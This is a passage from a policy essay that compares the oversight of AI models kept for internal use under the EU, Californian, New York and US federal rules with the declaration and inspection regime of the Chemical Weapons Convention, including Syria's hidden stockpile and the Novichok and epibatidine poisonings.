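| California's SB 53 | Training a model, or starting to | 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Confidential summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports within 15 days | None in the law |
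| New York's RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | As in California | Registration; confidential summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | None in the law |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Training a model, or planning to | 10²⁶ FLOP | Training plans, security measures and safety test results | None in the order |

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. They report that it has already inspired a similar framework in Illinois. Kwon and Casper read the California and New York statutes and found no independent way for either state to verify the summaries. For now, "trust but verify" describes the aim better than the law itself, and Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need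 to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

The revenue threshold makes the law depend partly on release, even though the law seems to cover models before then. A company earns most of its revenue from models it has released, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train an enormous model and still avoid the heavier duties, including the summaries about internal use.

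### What Washington has tried

The federal government once had a rule that applied from the training stage. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

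This reporting requirement resembled the chemical treaty's declarations more closely than anything now in force, because it covered planned activity and equipment as well as the finished product, but it provided for no inspectors. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The order did not last long enough to show whether companies would have reported honestly.

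A Senate bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further on access than the order. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those that refused, or deployed a model without complying, would face fines of at least $1 million a day. But the bill defines deployment as providing a model outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not cover internal models. Kwon and Casper note that a company could break the bill's rules with an internal model for years without being caught, unless a whistleblower came forward or the company released the model.

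Current federal arrangements are voluntary. President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled. An auditor inside a company could examine training and internal use, which no American statute currently provides for. But because the accord is voluntary, a company that pays its auditor can also end the arrangement.

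### Three gaps, and what has changed

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the two state laws and the Senate bill as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps in all of them. It is unclear how far each one applies to internal models. The checks are designed for a finished product, but internal models keep changing. Regulators also depend on companies to tell them which internal models exist.

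They illustrate the problem of constant change with a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. Each adjustment looks minor. By March the model may be considerably more capable, yet the company has never made a change it considers large enough to report. The EU's Code handles this somewhat better than the states, because events such as giving a model new tools can require a fresh assessment. But the company still judges whether its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined".

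The paper's table needs correcting for Europe. On information, it lists the documents that companies must send but omits the Article 52 notification, which can alert the Commission before training starts. It also predates the July 2026 regulation and the enforcement powers that followed in August, so it doesn't show that the Commission can now investigate beyond the documents a company sends. On scope, the table should include the exemption for purely internal processes and the sentence that seems to deny it to the largest models. With these corrections, the information gap is narrower and the scope gap looks more complicated.

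The American entries are less out of date. The White House accord may put auditors inside six companies, but it gives regulators no new legal right to enter them.

### The case for starting at release

The EU AI Act exempts most research because, according to Recital 25, the law should respect freedom of science and "should not undermine research and development activity". Much research comes to nothing, and scientists who need permission for each experiment will try fewer. Kwon and Casper, who want more oversight of internal use, accept that a poorly chosen boundary for that oversight could discourage useful experiments.

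This argument is strong against licences but applies only weakly to notifications, because telling the Commission how much computation a training run will use doesn't stop anyone from starting it. Thresholds also exempt most academics. When drafting its Guidelines, the Commission first proposed a lower threshold for general-purpose models. It raised the threshold to 10²³ FLOP after deciding that some of its smaller examples, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of the models the Act was meant for.

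A related worry is the cost to small developers. An older European Commission explanation of the Act put the cost of training a model at the 10²⁵ threshold in the tens of millions of dollars or euros, which is more than most small companies can afford. That may change as computing gets cheaper, because a fixed threshold will cover smaller firms unless the Commission uses its power to raise it. California's revenue test protects small firms more reliably, but it misses well-funded start-ups with no revenue.

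The more interesting objection is that harm depends on use. The same weights can help a doctor or a criminal, and nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. A regulator notified before training has only a number and perhaps some forecast test scores, which is little basis for forbidding anything. It seems better to wait until the model exists and people have a particular use for it, then make rules for medicine, banking or weapons.

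Regulating use works well for harm that customers cause, but less well when a model breaks out of a test or a thief steals the weights before anyone has used them. The principle also gives no reason to exempt internal use. If a bank would need safeguards before letting a model change its software, so should an AI company. Kwon and Casper similarly argue that comparable models should face the same safety requirements whether a company sells them or keeps them. Applied consistently, the principle supports rules that begin at first serious use, which may be months before release, and exempt only training and early testing.

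A lawmaker who accepted this would still have to define serious use. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria reflect the risk, but a regulator would mostly have to rely on the company's own answers. A law could instead count the total computation a company uses to run the model. That is easier to measure and harder to evade, but a heavily used model that sorts emails would count for more than a lightly used one that looks for security flaws.

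Release has the practical advantage of being visible to everyone, unlike any of these alternatives. A rule that applied earlier but that no one could check would burden honest companies and leave the others alone. The statutes alone are not enough to judge how serious this problem is. Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission, but there is no way to tell from the text whether companies notify on time or keep their estimates low to avoid notifying. California's summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot count them. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, whereas chemical inspectors have been visiting declared sites since 1997.

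## How the Chemical Weapons Convention allows research and inspects it

Inspectors have visited chemical sites since 1997, but they routinely check only part of what the Chemical Weapons Convention bans. Article II applies its test of purpose, type and quantity to any chemical whose action on life processes can kill people or animals, temporarily incapacitate them or permanently harm them, regardless of its origin or production method. The same test applies to precursors, the ingredients that react to form a toxic chemical.

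### A ban wider than any list

Chlorine, for example, is not on any of the Convention's lists. A waterworks may keep tonnes of it to disinfect drinking water, but an army that fills shells with it has made chemical weapons.

Purpose alone would be a weak test, because anyone can claim a good one. An outsider can compare the claim with the type and quantity of the chemicals. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the Convention illustrates the test of type with law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but they may not use nerve gas to catch escaping prisoners. As for quantity, a laboratory that claims to test gas masks would struggle to explain having enough agent to fill thousands of shells. Armed forces may also keep toxic chemicals for uses that don't involve poisoning anyone, such as fuels, lubricants and cleaners.

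The Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and open to inspectors, not what counts as a weapon. According to the American analysis, the broad definition of a weapon is meant to cover "all known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals" in amounts that no permitted purpose justifies. A government whose chemists develop a new nerve agent for its army therefore breaks the Convention straight away, even if no other state has heard of the substance.

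The weakness is that an unlisted agent does not trigger the strict declarations and inspections that apply to a listed one. States can add chemicals to the schedules, but they do so slowly. They made their first change in 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1, the strictest list, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), the Director-General, who heads the organisation, evaluated the first proposal in December 2018, members approved the changes in November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. If an undeclared laboratory was already working with one of these chemicals and planned to continue in 2021, its government had until 2 October to declare it. Making weapons from the added chemicals was already illegal,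 so the amendment mainly extended the checks.

### How much of a Schedule 1 chemical a country may make

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part VI*, contains the rules for Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin and sulfur mustard. These chemicals may be used only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, a narrower set of purposes than for other chemicals. A country may hold at most 1 tonne of them in total at any time, and may acquire at most 1 tonne in a year, whether by making them, importing them or taking them from old weapons stocks. Even within these limits, the types and quantities must be strictly limited to what the country's permitted purposes justify.

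By default, a country makes all its Schedule 1 chemicals in one place, which the Annex calls a single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. One advantage of limiting equipment is that an inspector can measure a vessel during a visit, whereas checking past output means relying heavily on records.

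Chemists may also work at some other sites. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, such as testing masks and detectors. Any number of others may each make between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. The government must approve all of these sites. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals are exempt from declarations and routine inspections.

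A laboratory that makes exactly 100 grams fits neither description. The American rules settle this by requiring declarations only above 100 grams, according to *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

The exemption does not cover defensive military work, so a chemist who makes even one gram of agent to test an army's gas masks must do so at the country's small-scale facility or its protective facility. Each country may have only one of each. Defensive research was probably left out because it comes closest to weapons research. Testing a mask properly requires real agent, and the results also show what gets through masks. A country could have used an exemption for small defence laboratories to hide a secret weapons programme.

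The output of exempt laboratories counts towards each country's one-tonne limit, but nobody has to declare it, so the OPCW cannot add it up. This hardly matters for the total quantity, because it would take more than 10,000 laboratories working just below the exemption limit to make a tonne. It may matter more for knowledge, because chemists can learn a good deal from a few grams. The Convention in effect allows this risk so that medical researchers don't face excessive paperwork.

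Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts production plants. Members must destroy their chemical weapons production facilities or, in exceptional cases, convert them to peaceful use. The term covers plants designed, built or used since 1946 to make Schedule 1 chemicals, or other chemicals that can be used as weapons and have no permitted use above 1 tonne a year. The single small-scale facility is exempt, as is any plant with a capacity below 1 tonne a year. Plants where such a chemical is an unavoidable by-product are also exempt if it makes up no more than 3 percent of the total product and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. Capacity means what a plant could make in a year, so running a large plant slowly doesn't exempt it.

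Schedule 1 chemicals may cross borders only between member states. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a shipment, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country. The 30-day rule has one exception. Governments may give notice as late as the time of transfer for medical or diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison.

### What states declare about Schedule 1 sites

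A country that plans a new Schedule 1 site must tell the OPCW at least 180 days before work begins. For a single small-scale facility, it must supply the precise location, a detailed technical description, an equipment list and diagrams. For other declarable sites, it must supply the name, location and a technical description. Before the site starts operating, the country must also sign a facility agreement with the OPCW that sets out the inspection procedures. It must give another 180 days' notice before any later change to the details in its first declaration.

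The country must then submit two declarations a year for each site. The first is due at least 90 days before the year begins and covers which chemicals the country plans to make there, how much and for what purpose. For sites other than the single small-scale facility, it must also include the expected production periods. The second is due within 90 days after the year ends. It covers what the site made, which precursors it used, how much agent it consumed and why, what it sent to other sites, the most it stored at any time and how much was left on 31 December.

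Inspectors can use these figures to check that the stock at the start of the year, plus whatever the site made or received, minus whatever it used up or sent away, roughly equals the stock at the end. If 300 grams are missing, the site has to explain where they went.

The single small-scale facility and the protective facility must also declare their production methods, but research and pharmaceutical sites do not have to. This exemption presumably helps drug companies protect trade secrets.

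Companies file with their own governments, which report to the OPCW. In the United States, a company must declare a new site to BIS 200 days in advance, which leaves the government 20 days to meet the international deadline. The site then counts as approved unless BIS objects within 30 days.

Inspectors check different things at different sites. At the single small-scale facility, they verify that the declared quantities are correct and that the total does not exceed 1 tonne. On their first visit, they also check the reaction vessels. At the smaller declared sites, they verify that the site makes only the Schedule 1 chemicals it has declared, that nobody has diverted any of these chemicals, and that the quantities are correct and "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". Checking that the quantities fit the purpose takes scientific judgement as well as weighing and counting, because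 a company might truthfully declare 4 kilograms for a drug trial that needs only 400 grams.

The Annex also provides for monitoring instruments at these sites. It sets no fixed number of visits, and their frequency depends on the risk from the chemicals, the characteristics of the site and the work done there.

When inspectors find a gap in a declaration, they usually start by asking the state to correct it. In 2020 the OPCW explained how it would handle work on the newly listed chemicals that a state had left out of its report on the past year. Inspectors would record "an issue requiring further attention", ask the state to correct its declaration and keep the file open until it did. This is a reasonable response to an honest mistake, but a state that left the work out deliberately would at first be treated the same way.

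### Looser rules for ordinary industry

According to the UK government's guidance for plant sites (2016), the schedules roughly reflect how much commercial use a chemical has and how relevant it is to chemical warfare. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use to make plastics, is on Schedule 3. A ceiling of 1 tonne for a whole country would shut such factories down, so Schedules 2 and 3 have no national ceilings. Instead, plants must be declared if they handle more than a threshold amount, and can be inspected above a higher threshold.

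The rules for Schedule 2 are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part VII*, and those for Schedule 3 are in the *Verification Annex, Part VIII*. The *Verification Annex, Part IX*, covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, meaning separate, identifiable carbon compounds. The declaration threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The duty to declare applies to sites that exceed the annual thresholds below.

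| Chemicals | Must declare above | Open to routine inspection above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
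| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes of one chemical | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals in total | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to making, processing or consuming a chemical, and a site is covered if it exceeded them in any of the past three years or expects to next year. For the other tiers, only production counts. States must declare planned work with Schedule 2 chemicals, or planned production of Schedule 3 chemicals, at least 60 days before the year begins. They can add activities later with five days' notice, for example when a factory wins a new order. Plants that make only explosives or hydrocarbons, such as fuels, are exempt from the rules for unlisted chemicals.

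One aim of inspections in all these tiers is to confirm that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals, so inspectors also visit factories that handle no scheduled chemicals. A pesticide plant with the right ingredients may be able to make much more dangerous chemicals, and the threshold for unlisted chemicals brings some of these plants into the inspection system.

Inspectors also have weaker powers at plants lower in the table. At Schedule 2 plants, they have access to records, as appropriate, and take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. At the other plants, sampling is optional. Inspectors there can see records only if they and the host state agree that the records would help, and they need the host state's consent to send samples to an outside laboratory.

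The Annex also limits routine inspections to two a year at any site in these tiers. Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted chemicals share a national annual limit of three inspections plus 5 percent of the country's declared sites, up to 20. A country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight inspections a year, so inspecting them all would take more than 12 years, even without repeat visits. The OPCW picks sites at random, weighted for risk and geography, so a manager can't predict when inspectors will come but can be fairly confident that they won't come in a given year.

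### A routine inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part II* sets out the general procedure for inspections. The OPCW tells the host government which site it will inspect, when the team will arrive and who is on it. The government must acknowledge the message within an hour. Governments can reject individual inspectors only before they receive notice of a visit. This prevents a host from delaying an inspection by objecting to inspectors one by one.

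The team arrives at an agreed point of entry, usually an airport. Officials may check that the team's equipment matches the approved list, and must then help the team reach the site within 12 hours. Before the inspection begins, site staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the layout, the work and the safety rules.

Inspectors choose what to examine, within the limits of any facility agreement. They can read relevant records and interview staff, though the host's representatives are present and can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the team submits the question to the host in writing and can record any refusal to answer in its report. Inspectors may not operate the plant themselves, so they have to ask the host's staff to run a pump, for example. The host's staff also take the photographs, and each side keeps a copy.

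When inspectors need a sample, a member of the host's staff normally draws it while they watch, and the host may keep a portion. If possible, the inspectors analyse the sample on site with their own equipment. If it has to go elsewhere, at least two laboratories designated by the OPCW must analyse it. Using more than one laboratory protects the host from a single laboratory's mistake and makes a positive result harder for the host to dismiss.

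If something remains unclear, inspectors can ask for an explanation and then for a photograph of the object or building. Within 24 hours after the inspection, they go through their written preliminary findings with the host, whose representative countersigns them. The signature acknowledges the findings but does not imply agreement. The team completes a confidential report within 10 days, and the host can attach comments. If doubts remain, the Director-General asks the state for clarification. If the facts suggest a violation, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states.

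The procedure depends on the host's cooperation at almost every step. This is less of a weakness than it may sound, because reporting that the host refused to answer a question or open a door is often enough, and inspectors rarely have to prove that the host is lying.

### A challenge inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of a violation should first ask it for an explanation, which is due within 10 days. But the suspecting state can demand a challenge inspection without waiting for the explanation. It must name the provision it thinks the other state has broken and supply the information behind its suspicion.

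The request goes to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 of the 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead, so abstentions help the inspectors. If the Convention instead required a vote to approve each inspection, the accused state's friends could block one by abstaining.

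The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part X*, sets the timetable. These are the limits for a site that the host has never declared.

| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after landing | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after landing | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another that contains all of it |
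| 36 hours after landing | The team reaches the boundary and starts watching the exits itself |
| 108 hours after landing | The host lets the team inside |
| 84 hours of inspection | The team finishes, unless the host agrees to an extension |

The long gap before entry gives the two sides up to 72 hours to negotiate the boundary. If they cannot agree, the host's boundary stands, but the host must still provide access inside the area the accuser requested. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, a host could have five days between learning of the inspection and letting inspectors in.

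Inspectors can work outside during much of that time. They may take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the boundary. They may not search people or departing private cars, but they may examine other vehicles leaving the site, though the host may restrict how closely. The host may not be able to remove every chemical trace from a building in five days, but it has time to remove documents.

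Once inspectors are inside, "managed access" rules let the host protect secrets while inspectors still get answers. The host may put papers away, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains chemicals on the schedules or their breakdown products, so that the result reveals nothing about a secret fuel or drug. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to inspect from a larger group or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a sensitive room.

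In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift one corner of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Suppose the accuser suspects a nerve agent plant in a building where the army also keeps a secret radar. The inspectors need to see that the covered object is not a reaction vessel, but they don't need to see the radar's controls. With chemicals, they can often tell from shape, pipes and residues without learning the secret. If they were looking for an AI training run instead, logging off the computers would restrict the inspection much more.

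A host may invoke national security and take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, but it may not use either to conceal a violation. If the host and the inspectors disagree about whether a refusal is justified, nobody on site can force the host to grant access. The team must report how much access and cooperation it received, and the final report goes to every member state. The Executive Council then considers whether the host has broken the Convention and whether the accuser abused its right to demand an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the costs.

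### Four sites in one country

Suppose one member state has four sites that make Schedule 1 chemicals. Each year, a university makes 60 grams for cancer research, a drug company makes 4 kilograms, a defence laboratory makes 40 grams to test detectors, and a state facility makes 600 kilograms. Together they make 604.1 kilograms, which is within the national limit of one tonne.

The university has nothing to declare to the OPCW and receives no routine inspections. Its work is plausible, since some cancer treatments contain very small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*. In Britain, the university would still need a national licence for any production. Officials and experts from Dstl would visit before granting it, a police adviser would review security, and the licence would cap the amount the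 laboratory could make and hold. An American university would need no approval from BIS for the same 60 grams. If the researchers planned to make 120 grams next year, their government would have to declare the laboratory 180 days before they passed the limit. The researchers would therefore have to forecast their output, as AI companies must forecast computation under the EU's rules.

The drug company needs its government's approval, a declaration 180 days before it starts, a facility agreement and the two annual declarations. It must admit inspectors, who will ask whether its work needs 4 kilograms and whether any of the chemical has gone elsewhere. It can keep its production method out of the declaration. To make more than 10 kilograms a year, it would have to move production to the single small-scale facility, the only site allowed to make that much. Britain has no industrial site that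 makes enough of these chemicals to require declaration.

The defence laboratory makes less than the university but has to declare everything, because testing detectors is a protective purpose. The state facility is already the country's single small-scale facility, so the laboratory must be its one protective facility. The government has to identify it as the protective facility, declare its production methods and quantities, and let inspectors in. A second defence laboratory could not legally make even a gram of these chemicals, though it could receive some from the state facility or the first laboratory, and the supplier would declare the shipment. If the second laboratory belonged to an American company, it would also face a national ban, because BIS's rules forbid private producers to make Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes.

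Only the single small-scale facility could make 600 kilograms. It must keep to the vessel limits, declare its equipment, methods and output, and accept inspections and monitoring instruments. The government must also be able to justify the amount, and 600 kilograms seems far more than research or detector testing would need. The inspectors' stated aims at this site are narrower than at the drug company. Part VI requires them to check that the declaration is correct and the total is no more than a tonne, but does not explicitly require them to compare the quantity with the country's needs. Another state that doubted the justification could ask for an explanation or demand a challenge inspection.

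A challenge inspection could reach all four sites, including the university, which is exempt from declaration. The three declared sites would have to admit the team within about 27 hours of its landing, allowing 24 hours for travel and three for the briefing. The university could take up to 108 hours to admit it.

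## What chemical inspections have caught and missed

In 2025, OPCW inspectors made 200 visits to declared laboratories and chemical plants in 39 countries, meeting the year's target. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) mentions no violation at any of them. Also in 2025, inspectors in Syria took samples containing a chemical warfare agent from a site that the former government had never declared.

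### A year of routine inspections

About two-thirds of the 200 visits were to plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The British figures below come from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

| Type of site | Inspections worldwide, 2025 | British organisations that filed declarations, 2025 | Inspections in Britain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Schedule 2 | 49 | 9 | 0 |
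| Schedule 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 130 | 66 | 3 |

Inspectors visit the most dangerous sites fairly often. According to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025), 24 countries have each declared at least one Schedule 1 facility, so the 11 visits covered fewer than half of these facilities. Inspectors have visited Britain's only declared one, at Porton Down, every other year since 2013, so staff there can probably guess when to expect the next visit. This matters less than it would for a surprise search, because the inspectors check a running account of the stock, which has to add up whenever they come.

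An ordinary plant may wait much longer for an inspection. The Director-General did not say how many plants were open to inspection in 2025, so the share inspected worldwide is unknown, but Britain's figures give some idea of it. In 2024 inspectors made six visits to British producers of unlisted chemicals, about as many as the national limit allows. At that rate they would need 11 years to visit all 66 producers once, and at three visits a year they would need 22.

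Even these rates depend on inspectors being able to travel. They made nine visits to Britain in 2019 but two in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections worldwide for 2026, but its Director-General warned in March that insecurity, rising costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing them all.

Declarations are often late. According to the OPCW, 90 countries with something to declare had reported their 2024 activities by the end of March 2026, and 21 of them had missed the deadline. Belgium was a day late and Kuwait almost a year. Serbia, which has a Schedule 1 facility, was nearly four months late. Countries did better with their Schedule 1 plans for 2026. Three of the 24 missed the October deadline, and the last of these still arrived eight weeks before the year began.

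Another 11 countries reported that they had nothing to declare for 2024. The other 92 of the OPCW's 193 members, including Syria, filed nothing. Many of them probably have no relevant industry, but the OPCW's lists do not separate those countries from any that failed to report.

There is also no public count of the discrepancies that inspectors find, because their reports are confidential. The OPCW has two procedures from 2013 for undeclared Schedule 1 work, one for when inspectors discover it and one for when a government volunteers the information. The OPCW evidently expected both situations to arise, but it's unclear how often they have.

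### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, under Western pressure over alleged gas attacks. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, a third more than outsiders had assumed, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*. The declaration could therefore easily have passed for candid.

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) states that other countries have destroyed all the declared chemicals removed from Syria in 2014, and that inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

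But since 2014, the OPCW's staff have reported 26 issues with the declaration and settled only seven. The other 19 involve what may be large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The staff therefore knew for years that the declaration was unreliable, but not where the missing weapons were.

The OPCW knew that Syria's declaration was incomplete but could not make Syria correct it. In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues, but Syria did neither. In April 2021, the member states suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had imposed this penalty on a member, according to Newsday. President Bashar al-Assad's government still did not comply. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025) refers to "11 years of obstruction by the former regime".

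After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities began letting inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. If even a quarter of these were part of it, Assad's government left out about half of its sites. Most of them still need to be checked. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four might have to be declared. The OPCW (2026) has also begun a full inventory of the programme's sites, equipment and munitions.

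| Finding | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Two warfare agents in decaying barrels buried in the ground | Site visits in August 2025 and January 2026, then laboratory analysis |
| Signs of nerve agents at another location | A site visit in November 2025, then laboratory analysis |
| 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo | Interviews with chemical weapons experts from the Assad era |
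| Dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets | Visits to undeclared locations in May 2026, with the new government's help |
| More than 57,000 pages of records | The new government handed over 37 boxes in January and March 2026 |

Inspectors needed samples to confirm what the barrels held, but they first had to reach the barrels. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's top disarmament official, credited the May discoveries to the access and documents the new government had provided, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The discoveries included rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus.

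The experts told the OPCW about the cylinders in August 2025, but inspectors could not visit until the area was safe. The OPCW advised the Syrian authorities to leave everything in place. When the inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, they found 14 large storage containers, all empty, and officials told them the cylinders were gone. The next day, the officials said the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. Inspectors went to the scrapyard and saw parts that may have come from them. Syria opened an investigation. The inspectors had a good tip and a cooperative host, but they lost evidence because they arrived five months after the tip.

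Some caution about the findings is reasonable. Russia's delegate told the UN Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and had "long ago compromised itself". The new government also has an interest in exposing its predecessor and wanted its voting rights back. But dozens of bombs and rockets are much harder to dismiss than testimony would be. France complained that they were "only just beginning to reveal" how much Assad had hidden.

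The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026, according to DW. In August, an OPCW team verified that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, as Nakamitsu reported in L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*. *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reported the verified destruction of a first chemical missile in November.

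### Novichok and other poisons in small amounts

Assad's government hid enough weapons to fill warehouses, but an assassination requires far less. The Novichok nerve agents show that a list of chemicals may be of little help in such cases.

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents late in the Cold War. One of them, Vil Mirzayanov, exposed the programme in the 1990s, but the agents stayed off the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Governments had a reason to hesitate, because listing a chemical publicly reveals what it is.

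Routine inspections gave no warning before attackers used a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The attack poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived. That July, a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after coming into contact with the agent in a discarded perfume bottle. Scientists at Porton Down identified the agent, and laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the result. Britain blamed Russia, which denies involvement.

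In response to the attack, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed additions to Schedule 1, and Russia submitted its own proposals, according to the OPCW. Members adopted both sets in 2019, but the changes took effect only 27 months after the attack.

In August 2020, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight. The OPCW reported that the poison in his blood and urine resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list. Navalny survived but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026, five European governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South and Central American frog.

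Epibatidine is more toxic than the nerve agent VX, according to the Director-General. Chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s, hoping to develop new painkillers, but they gave up on the painkillers because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. Medical research can therefore show how to make a poison. The Director-General confirmed that the Convention bans using epibatidine to kill, but the ban doesn't help inspectors find a laboratory making it.

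These cases show a limit of rules based on quantity. The one-tonne ceiling makes it harder to prepare for a war, but a murder may take only milligrams, far less than the 100 grams a medical laboratory can make each year without declaring it. Listing the Novichok agents brought them under the strictest checks, but a government planning a murder would be unlikely to declare the poison.

Lowering the exemption to zero would not have stopped either attack, and it would have burdened the laboratories that study antidotes. Such permitted work also helps states recognise a new poison, as Porton Down did after Salisbury.

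### Why no state has demanded a challenge inspection

The Convention lets members demand an inspection of an undeclared site, but no member has ever done so. Governments seldom explain why they chose not to, so researchers have to infer the reasons from what the governments did instead.

Governments are probably more cautious because an open accusation can damage diplomatic relations, and the accused state might respond by demanding entry to the accuser's own secret sites. These risks can't be the whole explanation, though, because many governments have accused Russia openly. According to The Trench's *OPCW*, 55 members issued a joint statement on Navalny's poisoning in 2021. Britain and 44 other members had also formally put questions to Russia that October.

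Fear that inspectors would find nothing better explains the Russian cases. The accusing state has to name a site, but a few grams of agent could have come from almost any well-equipped laboratory. The accused state might then have days to remove evidence, and if inspectors found nothing, it could cite their report for years.

Governments can also invite inspectors into their own country, which is less confrontational than demanding a challenge inspection in someone else's. Ukraine has asked for OPCW technical missions on its territory, and three of them have confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas that is banned as a method of warfare. Such missions show what was used but not where it was made, and the OPCW has a standing mandate to identify the users only in Syria. There was also less need for a challenge inspection in Syria, because the Executive Council's decision of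 September 2013 already allowed inspectors to visit other sites that a member state linked to the programme. That access did not overcome the obstruction, however.

When chemical weapons use was alleged in Sudan's civil war, the OPCW's staff had no authority to act on their own initiative. The Director-General called the allegations "of serious concern" but said in March 2026 that the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action. The governments involved were discussing the matter under the Executive Council. Sudan had filed its declaration for 2024 on time, reporting no declarable activities. The declaration could be accurate even if the allegations are true, because someone can use a common chemical such as chlorine as a weapon without running a declarable plant.

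The possibility of a challenge inspection may deter some states from cheating, but it did not persuade Assad's government to give up its hidden weapons. After almost three decades without a request, a first one may also look like a major escalation.

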